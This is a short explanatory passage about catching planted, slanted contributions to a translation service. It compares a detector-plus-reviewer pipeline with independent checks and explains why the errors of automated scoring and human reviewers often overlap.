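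Reviewers who read only flagged contributions never see what the detector misses. If the detector misses 10% of planted contributions and reviewers approve 5% of the planted ones they read, 14.5% get through, because the reviewers' mistakes add 4.5% to the 10% that were never flagged. If reviewers read everything and the detector checked everything separately, only 0.5% would get past both, provided that their mistakes were unrelated. A company can find out what its detector misses by also giving reviewers a small random sample of unflagged contributions.

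Many of the mistakes that automatic checks and reviewers make would be related. A scoring model, like a reviewer, may accept a fluent but slanted translation such as "illegal immigrant" for *indocumentado*. Both may rely on the same list of sensitive names, which leaves out a politician who was unknown when the company compiled it. In a language with few speakers online, the company may have neither enough text to train a good detector nor an employee who can read the corrections. If it trains the detector on its reviewers' past decisions, the detector will also learn to approve the false translations that they approved.
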